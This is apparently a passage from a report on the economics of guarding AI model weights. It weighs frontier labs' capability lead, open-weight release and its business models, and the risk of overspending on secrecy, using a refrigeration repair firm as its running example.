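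The leading laboratories stay ahead by improving their models quickly. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight developers are always catching up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since the arrival of reasoning models. If a leading laboratory stopped improving its models and open-weight developers continued at that pace, an eight-point lead, the average in early 2026, would disappear in about seven months. Staying ahead is expensive because the cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year.

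**Open release** deliberately gives up secrecy and exclusivity in exchange for users the developer could never have reached alone. Mozilla's report describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline, from a model stored on the phone. Customers can also keep their data private by running an open-weight model on their own machines, and outside engineers may improve the model for free.

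Some investors think open release can be profitable. CAISI reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, so that value reflects expected future income much more than present income. When anyone may host a model, competition pushes the price of using it down towards the cost of the chips. Open release therefore works best for a company that earns its money from something else, such as cloud computing. The refrigeration firm earns its money from repairs, but its competitors do too, and they could download the model and use it in their own repair work.

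### When protection costs more than it saves

Gershenson and Pope warn that companies may spend too much on protecting secrets. As AI makes information easier to find, courts may expect stronger measures, and owners may enter an arms race to provide them. That money and time could otherwise go toward producing valuable information. If a model has an eight-month lead, an engineer who spends three months on access rules might have contributed more by helping to finish the next model sooner.

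The warning applies less to measures that can be reused for later models. A key management service or a well-designed table of access rights can protect next year's model too, at little extra cost. The refrigeration firm's repair records stay valuable for many years, so protecting them is worth more effort than protecting any one version of the weights.

Protection can also be temporary. Once a free model matches the firm's old one, the firm can stop requiring two approvals to copy the old weights, but it should first check that the old model cannot reproduce confidential repair records or reveal a method that the new one still uses. A leading laboratory also has to consider whether criminals could misuse the old model, which may remain dangerous long after it stops being profitable.
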